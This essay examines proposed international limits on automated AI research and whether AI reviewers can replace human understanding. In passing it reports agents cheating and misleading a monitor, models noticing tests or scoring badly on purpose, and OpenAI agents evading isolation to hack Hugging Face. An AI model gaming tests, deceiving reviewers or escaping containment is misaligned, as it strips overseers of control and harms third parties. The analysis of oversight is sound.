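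A former employee of a leading company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", a remark that favours crude limits. A count of chips or automated tasks will sometimes give the wrong answer, but it leaves less room for argument than an examiner's opinion of what an engineer understands. Another researcher came close to proposing a line on understanding, saying that a major milestone would be the point where people can't understand how the model works at all. That milestone concerns the model's inner workings, though, which no one fully understands today.

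The interviews are a useful record of arguments but a poor guide to how many researchers hold them. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. Ten of those came through recommendations and professional connections. A single author devised the categories for the answers, and the team used Claude to sort participants' positions. The interviews predate the large rise in automation during 2026, so some participants may have changed their minds. The team did not ask participants to choose between a line on automation and one on understanding. Participants' doubts about measurement apply to both, and probably more strongly to understanding.

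### Limits on computing power

Computing power, or compute, is the number of calculations that chips perform to train and run AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues call it the most robust tracker of AI capabilities and compare chips to the uranium in a nuclear programme. They report a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard tests. That correlation is now a weaker guide because companies also improve their models through further training and by letting them compute for longer before they answer, though these methods still need chips.

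Chips are also easier to control than ideas or knowledge, and easier for a rival to count. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that leading AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives considerable leverage to anyone who wants to restrain AI development.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* turns this into detailed rules, written for American companies but with an international version in mind. Its main suggestion is that a company spend at least 70% of its compute serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% to make its models more capable. A company with 100,000 chips could use up to 5,000 to build its next model. Some safety research also makes models more capable, and AI Futures Project assumes this would be equivalent to spending another 5% of compute on capabilities.

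A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so the rule requires the company to publish the code and results from that 25%, with a few exceptions. A company that used those chips to improve its products would pay for the work and then give it to its competitors. Publication removes the need to judge what the researchers intended, whereas a line on understanding would always require someone to judge what people know.

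A company could also get round the limit on the other side by selling its model to another firm, having that firm generate training data with it, and buying the data back. Or it could train on its customers' conversations. The rules would forbid both practices, and auditors with wide access to the company's systems would check for them. Even during a complete pause, engineers could keep making the software more efficient, so the same chips would do more when work resumed.

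A compute limit would stop a country from pulling ahead with a recipe its researchers can explain, which a line on understanding would allow. It would also slow companies whose work nobody understands, whether or not anybody had noticed the problem. But it would not require those companies to understand their work. A laboratory can test a new reward formula on a small model with a few hundred chips, and nothing in the 5% limit requires it to find out what the formula rewards.

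AI Futures Project also objects that a fixed percentage gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI could help with safety research. An international agreement could also leave many chips idle or busy with other work, and if it collapsed, countries could turn them all to AI research at once. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* raises the same worry about a pledge to stop before recursive self-improvement, as well as the question of how anyone would know when the pledge had begun to apply. A line on understanding has a similar problem, since a laboratory could let its agents pile up unread changes and accept them all when the agreement ended.

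A different rule would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay the use of the newest model, which is the most capable of sabotaging its successor, and the public would probably get to use it before it did AI research. The rule would have the greatest effect if progress became very fast, because models nine months apart would then differ greatly in capability. People who doubt that progress will become that fast would lose little by agreeing to the rule. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and the group thinks they could learn to do this.

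The nine-month wait comes closest to serving the same purpose as a line on understanding, because it would give people more time to study a model before relying on it. But an older model can still write more code than people read.

### Capability checkpoints and speed limits

States could also base the line on what finished models can do. *Coordinated Pausing (2023)* describes an early scheme of this kind for companies. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a test finds one, that developer stops and the others stop related work too. They resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds.

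Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that governments would keep to a scheme that pauses development when AI reaches certain capabilities, because armed forces want some of those capabilities, such as hacking. This objection is weaker against a line on understanding, though armed forces that were losing a war might accept a weapon that nobody could explain.

AI Futures Project would instead use tests to adjust the limits on compute. If models improved too fast, companies would have to spend a larger share of their chips on customers and safety. It suggests measuring progress with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests. Companies might train their models to score badly, but the group thinks auditors could detect this by giving the model extra training on AI research tasks to see what it can really do, and by having AI systems search the company's work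 for signs of cheating.

Tests apply to any dangerous model, including one that people wrote by hand and fully understand. But they can miss a model that has learned to look careful when it is being graded. A researcher who knows what the model was rewarded for is most likely to suspect this problem, but a check at the end of training does not require anyone to have that knowledge.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", and that governments then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He does not want to halt training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with speed limits meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, which he wrote in the earlier essay could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". His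 reason for a speed limit is therefore close to the reason others give for a line on understanding. However, he would limit speed to give understanding time to catch up, without requiring a check on whether it does.

Both Amodei's and AI Futures Project's proposals depend on outside evaluators who work inside the companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei saying they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the idea but writes that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. If American evaluators can't see everything at an American company, Chinese evaluators would see much less. Examiners testing human understanding would face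 the same obstacle.

AI Futures Project's preferred policy would limit risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to disaster, and the government would cap it. As an illustration, the group supposes that an unrestrained rush from the Automated Coder to AI that dominates the best human experts carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could cut this to about 40%. With three leading companies, that comes to roughly 1% a month for each. Such a cap could account for poor understanding directly, since an assessor who learned that nobody could explain the reward would have good reason to raise the estimate. But it would rely on judgement even more than an examination of the staff would, and the group expects the United States and China to struggle to agree on the assessors.

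Limits on speed and compute also have a political disadvantage, because they can lock in countries' relative positions. Amodei wants to slow down and also to keep advanced chips from China so that China doesn't overtake the United States. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", and President Trump also rejected a slowdown. A duty to understand one's own work does not lock in any country's position, although countries with more experts would find it easier to meet.

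IFP, an American think tank, more modestly suggests that Washington use its talks with Beijing to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of checking compliance. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination.

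## The case that checks by AI systems can replace human understanding

Even with limits on computing power or automation, laboratories would produce more AI-written work than their staff could read. Some people would have other AI systems check it. On this view, good checks make research safe even if no one on the staff can explain the work. A red line on human understanding would then stop safe research, so governments should agree on standards for the checks instead. Bodkin and colleagues mention two groups moving in this direction. Lu and co-authors have a research agenda for automating AI research without human inspection, and the startup Recursive uses automated reviewers to catch AI systems that cheat. Both acknowledge that safety is still an open problem.

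### Compilers, drugs and logs

Programmers already depend on machine instructions that hardly anyone reads. A compiler produces these instructions from code written in a language people can follow. Chan and colleagues compare AI research to programming with compilers. Higher-level languages let people build more complex software than they could in assembly, which is close to the machine's own instructions, and the software still does roughly what they intended. Compiler bugs are rare, though Chan and colleagues note that they can cause subtle problems.

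Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. Regulators can still approve a drug whose mechanism is unknown if trials show that it works and is safe enough.

The analogies to compilers and drugs both have limits. A compiler follows a written specification of what each line of code must do, and millions of people use the same compiler, so its mistakes tend to be found. An AI agent gets an instruction in ordinary English, and two agents with the same instruction may write different programs. Unlike a drug, an AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) cites tests in which Claude Mythos Preview mentioned being tested in about 1% of transcripts, while probes of its internal activity detected signs that it knew in 29%.

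The people who run a drug trial also understand it, and can explain how they chose the patients, what they measured and why the result isn't luck. So the example of aspirin shows that people can rely on a drug without knowing how it works, but not that they can rely on it without anyone understanding the trial. The standard for comprehension audits similarly allows people not to know a model's inner workings.

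The argument from records is stronger because it depends on how AI systems work. If a human engineer chose a setting months ago, a colleague who wants to know why has to rely on her memory. AI agents leave logs, written reasoning and a record of their internal activity, and Chan and colleagues think this makes the agents' work easier to audit than a person's. A company can also monitor its agents all the time, which employees would not accept.

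Only AI systems could read records on that scale. Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, would write about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time would read about 100 million words a day, so the agents would write roughly 10,000 times more than those people could read. The number of agents is an assumption, and a person could understand a finished change without reading every thought that led to it, but there can also be too many finished changes for people to review. With AI reviewers, Alder, the invented laboratory from the earlier example, might have accepted all 2,000 of its agents' weekly changes instead of 300.

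### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The best evidence that such a system could work comes from Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In this study, AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as lying under pressure, flattering users and helping with harmful requests. For each kind, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small model with two to seven billion parameters.

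An agent picked a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor, also built on Claude Opus 4.8, then read the code and rejected the method if it used test data or copied answers from a stronger model. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour, a separate evaluator scored it, and the agent tried again.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, a method that raises a model's rate of honest answers from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap to 100%. The best methods closed 82% of the gap for deception and 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success), but only 26% for flattery. So although the agents reduced all ten behaviours, some remained common. For each behaviour, the top method also did better than no training on a test the agents had never seen.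 The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. They proposed ideas for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues point out that this is not a direct comparison. The people could not see their scores and try again, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each behaviour, and picking the best of 150 noisy scores overstates how well that method works. Researchers at leading companies might also have done better with more time and resources. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has a more cautious title and describes the human methods as "one-shot".

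Even a fairer contest would show only who has better ideas. For a red line on human understanding, it matters more that a method could pass every test without anyone explaining why it worked. But people chose the behaviours and the tests, and Chen and colleagues expect them to keep doing so while agents search for methods. The agents' short papers were also meant to let a person find out what they had tried. The study is therefore good evidence that people can stop inventing the methods, but weaker evidence that they can stop understanding how the results are judged.

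A smaller experiment came closer to AI systems building their successors. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best solution closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. But Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to improve its score on the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only the ten behaviours.

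### Mathematics that a computer has checked

Mathematics offers a clearer example of results that computers confirmed before people understood them. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had solved ten problems that had each been open for at least a decade. It published the solutions with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean files contained no instances of "sorry", which marks an unproved step. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the proofs but credited the mathematical arguments to AI.

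On 6 October, OpenAI made a much larger release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The company plans to pay for workshops and conferences on understanding the main results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, so people still had to find any mistakes in most of them.

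Lean can confirm a proof that nobody understands because a formal proof is a list of small steps, each of which must follow a fixed rule. Take the claim that two even numbers add up to an even number. A number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself, so the two numbers can be written as *k* + *k* and *m* + *m*. Their sum is (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*), which is also a whole number added to itself. Lean checks that the rules of arithmetic allow each step. The check is the same whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and whether or not the author was trying to cheat.

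People still have to check that the claim is the one they meant. Suppose an AI system defined an even number as *k* + *k* + *k*. Lean would still accept the proof, but it would be a proof about multiples of three. Leo de Moura, who co-founded Lean, told a conference in spring 2026 that checking whether definitions match a paper's intent is "still going to be a human activity", according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026). In October, 32 mathematicians at a Harvard summit recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice and that experts guide the libraries of definitions that proofs depend on (Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026)).

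Many mathematicians also value understanding for its own sake. Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, said at the Stanford conference that the right measure of a proof is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". A comprehension audit tests engineers in a similar way. AGMAI, a group of mathematicians that advises AI companies, wants them to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) describes AI arguments that the people who requested them can't understand or verify. But neither Tao nor AGMAI suggests that a correct proof becomes dangerous when nobody understands it. Supporters of AI checks can cite mathematics as a real example of certainty without understanding, as long as somebody has understood the question.

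### Why most experiments cannot be checked this way

A machine-learning experiment doesn't produce a proof. When an AI agent reports that filtering out duplicated web pages makes a model better at mathematics, no set of rules can derive that conclusion from the scores. A computer can confirm that the code ran and that the reported scores match the log. It can also look for some kinds of cheating. For instance, if a useless filter has an even chance of scoring higher than no filter, an agent that runs the comparison five times and reports only the best result will show an improvement about 97% of the time. An AI reviewer with the full log would see all five runs.

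The reviewer would also have to judge whether the test measures mathematical ability or familiarity with a certain kind of question, and whether a gain in a small model will hold in one a thousand times larger. Running the full-size model would answer the second question, but the filter would already be part of the product by then.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a similar distinction in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on whether somebody has done it correctly, as with a proof. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. Others are dangerous because people consistently judge them badly, and Bowkis and colleagues think that deciding whether a new model is safe involves many of these. Nobody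 can safely release a model that might cause a catastrophe to see whether it does, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and decide how much the substitutes reveal.

Chen and colleagues accept that their results apply only to behaviours that existing tests or automated audits can measure. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to design more of the tests themselves as research becomes more automated. A flaw in one of those tests would affect all the later work that relied on it, and people would no longer contribute what they did in Anthropic's study.

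### Shared blind spots and convincing mistakes

Unlike Lean, which applies rules, an AI reviewer relies on judgement learned in training. Suppose each reviewer misses one flaw in ten. If three reviewers miss flaws independently, one flaw in a thousand will get past all of them. If the three are copies of the same model and miss the same flaws, one in ten will still get through, and adding more copies won't help. Real reviewers would probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

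The reward formula at Birch, the other invented laboratory, may have favoured answers that only looked careful. An AI reviewer trained with a similar formula might also favour such answers, and it would then approve Birch's formula for the same reason the first agent proposed it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that agents can share parameters, training data and training methods, so their mistakes are likely to be related. Ten papers by AI agents may all seem to show that a model is safe, but if they all make the same wrong assumption, they provide little more evidence than one.

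Anthropic's study gives some idea of how well current AI monitors work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 was the researcher, the monitor and the final judge of suspected cheating, so the 2.4% excludes any cheating that the system missed. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

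More capable agents may be better at hiding mistakes. Lermen, citing earlier work by Bengio and others, warns that they could exploit weak oversight by producing "false but compelling outputs". Bowkis and colleagues explain how this could happen without any intent to deceive. Training a system on human approval corrects the errors that people notice and leaves, or even rewards, the ones they miss. Hundreds of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, which warns of AI arguments that are wrong but hard to tell from correct proofs, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*.

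This objection also weakens the case for human understanding. An engineer who has read a convincing but false explanation will believe she understands the work, and may persuade an examiner that she does. Bowkis and colleagues worry that research could pass extensive human checks and still be catastrophically wrong. They think human judgement is too limited for more human review to solve this. They want better ways of training and supervising AI systems on these tasks, including ways of breaking a hard judgement into easier ones, but they say neither approach is ready.

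Lermen argues that any reliance on AI reviewers is circular, because a laboratory would need a trustworthy AI system to check the safety research meant to produce one. Using an older, weaker model as the reviewer could partly avoid this, for the same reasons that favour a nine-month wait before companies use a model for AI research. But an older model would also be less likely to notice a subtle flaw in a stronger model's work.

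### Who has to prove what

Bodkin and colleagues conclude that AI review is useful but can't replace human understanding until someone has shown that it is good enough. They would require human oversight until a company can make a strong safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe. They add that the systems that monitor AI agents are also software, so people need to understand them too. They know of no leading laboratory that has documented everyday use of the main research methods for supervising systems more capable than people.

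Checks by AI systems and comprehension audits are both untested where they matter, and it is reasonable to ask for proof of either before relying on it. No laboratory has tried comprehension audits, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading standards are immature. Nobody has shown that a laboratory whose staff pass such examinations makes fewer dangerous mistakes.

Researchers could compare the two by planting 100 flaws in a laboratory's AI-written work and having a team of people and a set of AI reviewers each look for them. If the people found 40 and the AI reviewers found 90, it would be hard to insist on a person understanding every change. But if the people found all ten that the AI reviewers missed, the laboratory would do best to keep both. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a related exercise in which one team hides errors in a collection of research papers and another team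 looks for them with AI help. They also suggest testing non-experts on problems that experts can already judge, because somebody has to know the right answers to mark the test. None of these tests could include a flaw that nobody, human or AI, knows how to recognise.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported that agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, and that hundreds of them had joined the attack. OpenAI didn't work out that its agents were probably responsible until after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. The failure was in monitoring the agents, rather than in a researcher approving a result she didn't understand.

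A red line on human understanding might have helped a little. The test and the barriers around it were part of the laboratory's work, so an examiner could have asked the team how an agent might get out. If nobody had been able to answer, the test would have stopped. But the examiner would have had to choose that test from all the company's work, and a team can give good answers and still overlook a hole. What the agents did after escaping depended on the model's inner workings, which comprehension audits don't cover. OpenAI could probably have complied with the line while its agents were inside another company's computers.

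The incident is also awkward for supporters of AI checks, because the records existed during the attack and whatever monitoring OpenAI had did not stop it. Supporters can fairly say that an automated monitor could have read all the messages as they arrived, which no human team could have done. The records also allowed investigators to reconstruct much of what the agents had done. But a full log protects people only if something reads it in time and has the power to shut the agents down.

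A foreign government can notice an attack like this more easily than a loss of understanding, because the victims can report it. If the agents had broken into that government's own computers, it would have had little basis for objecting under a red line on human understanding. The government would have needed a separate rule requiring laboratories to keep their agents contained.

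## Counting how much AI-written work people review

Laboratories already record who checked each change to their code, so counting those checks is the easiest way to look for a loss of human understanding. Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, a set of edits that colleagues can read and comment on before someone merges it into the shared code. The hosting service records the time and account name for every comment and approval.

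These records may be related to understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers said understanding the change was the hardest part of their job, and another in which participation in review helped predict how many defects appeared after release.

### Coverage, comments and delay

Review coverage is the share of changes that someone other than the author has reviewed. It can show that nobody looked at a change, but not whether the person who approved it read it.

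Comments per thousand lines is the number of comments reviewers attach to particular lines for every thousand lines added or deleted. A comment is some evidence that the reviewer read that part of the code. But a clear and correct change may need no comments, and the figure also falls when code gets wordier, even if people read as carefully as before.

Review delay is the time between the first human review and the merge. A long delay may mean that the reviewer is thinking hard or that the change is waiting in a queue.

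Suppose two reviewers each receive a 400-line filter for duplicated web pages. One approves it within two minutes. The other takes a day and leaves one comment asking why the filter keeps the first copy of a page instead of the longest. Coverage is 100% in both cases. The comment rate is zero for the first reviewer and 2.5 per thousand lines for the second, but the second reviewer's rate would also be zero if they had studied the filter all day and found nothing wrong.

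### Public AI projects from 2024 to 2026

Bodkin and colleagues measured coverage and comment rates in the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI. They collected pull requests from 2,135 repositories (project folders) on GitHub and compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They gave each pull request eight weeks to receive reviews, so that recent ones weren't at a disadvantage.

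They identified AI-written changes by the traces that some tools leave, such as a note in the change's description or an agent's account name. In the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests had such a trace. The real share must be higher, because some tools leave no trace by default and some ways of merging erase the traces. AI therefore probably wrote some of the work "without detected AI use".

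Among 337 regular contributors, the median person submitted about 6,300 lines of code in the first quarter of 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026, an increase of 183%. Even contributors with no detected AI use more than doubled their output.

| Who submitted the change | Coverage, early 2024 | Coverage, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
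|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no detected AI use | 77% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary accounts, detected AI use | none detected | 71% | none detected | 1.4 |
| High-volume accounts | 49% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Coverage of work without detected AI use stayed near 80%, while coverage of AI-assisted work was typically about 8 percentage points lower. The figures in the table count every change equally, so projects that merge the most changes have the most influence. Bodkin and colleagues also calculated coverage for each project separately, then averaged the results, giving more weight to projects with more regular contributors. By that method, there was no gap in June 2026, when coverage was 78% for both kinds of work.

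An invented example shows how both results can be true. A small project with 5 contributors merges 800 AI-assisted changes and 200 others, and reviews 60% of each. A large project with 45 contributors merges 200 AI-assisted changes and 1,800 others, and reviews 80% of each. If every change counts equally, people reviewed 64% of the AI-assisted changes and 78% of the others. Weighting each project's review rate by its number of contributors gives 78% for both kinds of change. The first method shows a gap because most of the AI-assisted changes came from the small project, which reviewed less of everything.

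A clearer warning comes from the 42 high-volume accounts, which each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. That volume usually takes automation, though Bodkin and colleagues did not check whether the accounts used AI. Their share of merged changes rose from about 5% to 15%, while their coverage fell from 49% to 20%. Part of that fall came from projects new to the study. In projects active throughout, coverage of these accounts was still about 44% in June 2026. Across all three groups, coverage fell from about 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026. A laboratory that reported only its ordinary accounts would show almost no change in coverage.

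Comment rates fell much further than coverage. By June 2026, AI-assisted work received comments at 36% of the early-2024 rate, and other work at 46%. This is roughly what would happen if people wrote more code and spent no more time reviewing it. If output rises 2.83 times and total review time stays the same, review time per line falls to about 35% of its earlier level.

The close match is partly luck, because the 2.83 describes the median regular contributor, while the comment rates cover everyone's reviewed work. The study's totals also suggest that most of the fall in comments per line came from longer changes, which may be less alarming. Reviewers made about 1.45 comments on the average reviewed change in early 2024 and about 1.1 in June 2026, a drop of a quarter. Meanwhile, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600 without detected AI use and 770 with it. If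 AI systems write wordier code, some of the decline is harmless, but if the extra lines do something, reviewers are questioning less of what the code does.

Other researchers report very different levels of review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% had any human participation. Some of that participation was people telling the agent what to do next, which is hardly an independent check. Bodkin and colleagues' 71% figure covers merged changes at prominent AI organisations and includes work that people wrote with AI help. Two governments could therefore each give an honest figure for "human review of AI code", and the figures could differ by more than 50 percentage points.

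People do not always review AI-written code less closely. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that, across 278,790 review conversations, AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code.

### A company that doubled its output

Public projects include volunteers and abandoned experiments, so a single company's internal records are a useful comparison. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a medium-sized business software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

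The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the average reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

The share of changes that people reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share they approved without comment stayed at roughly half. The median reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments a month but approved twice as many changes without comment as before.

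Review delay was a misleading measure of how much people reviewed. AI-authored changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. People also commented on them slightly more, which might suggest extra care. Across the company, the slowest tenth of changes took at least 66 hours at the peak in 2025, and this delay then fell. He and colleagues attribute the fall to changes that skipped careful human review. Changes that received a written human comment still waited longer in 2026 than before the rise in output. A government tracking the company's average delay would have seen it improve while people were reading less.

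The company's merge rate, the share of pull requests it accepted, fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-authored changes were not disproportionately followed by bug fixes over the next two weeks. The company lost 21 points of human coverage without a sudden drop in quality on these measures, which will encourage people who think AI reviewers can replace humans.

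This is still weak evidence that nothing was lost. A steady merge rate means little once approval has become easier to get. Developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, and supporters of a red line worry about the problems nobody notices. At Birch, the laboratory in the earlier example, nobody would have reversed the unexplained reward formula, because scores had gone up on every benchmark. He and colleagues say their measures miss hidden defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. They also did not test whether anyone understood the code, so their figures can't show whether understanding fell as fast as coverage, faster, or hardly at all.

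People may think they are more careful than these records suggest. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a survey of 239 practitioners, who said they were more likely to withhold approval from an AI-authored change when they were still unsure about it, and that they relied more on their own reasoning than on tests or explanations. The survey did not observe them reviewing.

### Time spent reviewing and errors that got through

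Measuring review time would catch some of the approvals that coverage misses. Chan and colleagues propose software that records how researchers divide their time between activities such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. An AI system could classify what is on each person's screen. Suppose ten engineers each spend ten hours a week on review. If there are 100 changes a week, each gets an hour of review on average. If there are 800, each gets seven and a half minutes, even if coverage remains 100%.

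Monitoring software can't tell whether someone with a file open is thinking about it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it would also miss mental effort and any thinking done away from the computer, and that employees might object to being watched. Some activities would be hard to classify. For example, when Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers, learning about the codebase was one of their most common uses of Claude. An hour spent that way might build real understanding or leave an engineer able only to repeat an AI system's summary.

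Chan and colleagues also propose studying the errors that got through. A company would take a random sample of AI-generated work, including code, analyses of experiments and records of how someone monitored a training run. For each item it would note whether a person had reviewed it, how much AI had helped with the review, what defects had been found, how serious they were and when they were discovered. If defects were much rarer in reviewed work than in the rest, that would be some evidence that human review was catching mistakes. The company would have to account for differences in the kind of work in each group, since people tend to review the riskier changes.

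Errors take time to surface, so a recent quarter can look better than it was. Suppose a laboratory normally lets 60 flaws through each quarter, and half of them are found within three months. In January its staff stop reading AI-written changes, and 100 flaws get through by the end of March. At the end of June the managers know about 50 of those. All 60 flaws from the same quarter a year earlier have been found by now, so the managers conclude that things have improved. They could avoid this mistake by comparing the number of flaws known three months after each quarter ended, which is 50 against 30. But they would still have to wait until June to learn what went wrong in January, and by then the flaws might be part of a trained model.

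Defects are also harder to define in research than in software, because most people can agree that a program crashes but may disagree about whether an analysis is wrong. Chan and colleagues add that one company might call a quick glance "human review" while another reserves the term for a detailed audit. They consider this the most laborious of their oversight measures, and companies may not want to publish a list of the mistakes they missed.

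Bodkin and colleagues suggest looking for signs of attention in the records of people's exchanges with AI agents. The records would show how precise the instructions were, how often people questioned or corrected the agent, and how long they spent inspecting its output. Nobody has piloted these measures, and most require access to a company's internal records. Bodkin and colleagues warn that steady figures would not prove that people understand the work well, that worsening figures would not prove that they understand it poorly, and that none of the measures has a clear threshold for when understanding has been lost.

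### How a laboratory could satisfy a coverage rule

A state that wanted a coverage rule would first have to choose the minimum share of changes that people must review. An 80% minimum would have put the public AI projects in breach in early 2024, before they used coding agents, while a 60% minimum would have let the business software company pass even when nearly a third of its changes got no human review.

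Whatever number a coverage rule sets, the easiest way to meet it is to approve changes without reading them. Staff would have a strong incentive to do this where human review is already the bottleneck, as it is at Anthropic according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If the rule didn't specify human reviewers, Anthropic would already have full coverage, because it runs an automated Claude reviewer on all proposed code changes, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*.

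A laboratory could also raise its coverage by dividing the same work into changes differently. Suppose it merges 100 changes a week and people review 60 of them. If it splits each reviewed change into three, people will have reviewed 180 out of 220, and coverage rises from 60% to 82%. If it instead combines the 40 unreviewed changes into four large ones, people will have reviewed 60 out of 64, or 94%. Nobody has read an extra line in either case. Counting lines instead of changes would stop this, but the laboratory could then pad its reviewed changes with long, harmless files.

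He and colleagues found little sign of a similar trick at the company they studied, although splitting work would have helped engineers reach their target. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share of very small changes fell. But those engineers' own employer had set their target, and a laboratory that would have to stop work if it missed a target would be under far more pressure.

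Comment counts are just as easy to inflate. Reviewers could add a few empty remarks to each change, or an AI agent could write and post them from an employee's account. Bodkin and colleagues limit how many comments they count per reviewer on each change, and they exclude accounts marked or named as bots. Neither precaution would catch an agent that posts a few plausible remarks under a person's name.

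Public code is also a poor stand-in for secret work. A company can publish well-reviewed tools while its agents write the training recipe for its next model in private. Bodkin and colleagues caution that their public projects differ from the laboratories' own research in several ways, including stronger incentives to hide AI contributions. Much research also never becomes a pull request. When an agent runs 200 experiments and reports that one training method works best, adopting that method may change only one setting in the code. A reviewer could correctly approve that change without knowing anything about the experiments.

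Even an honest laboratory with excellent figures could have stopped understanding its own work. Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional team whose software trains many versions of a model, scores them and passes the best one to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code. People reviewed every pull request, the automatic tests passed and review delay was normal. The one bad sign was that output had tripled while comments per line had fallen, so auditors looked closer. The team leader believed that the software left out any training run that had stopped early. In fact, it filled in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so it could rank an unfinished model first and pass it to other teams. Nobody on the team knew whether that had already happened.

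## Examining researchers on what they approved

The auditors had to ask to find out how that fictional team's software treated an unfinished run, because review records could not have shown it. Bodkin and colleagues want leading AI companies to hold such examinations regularly. They wrote their proposal, published in October 2026, for companies and regulators, so governments would have to adapt it before using it for a red line.

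### What the auditors ask about

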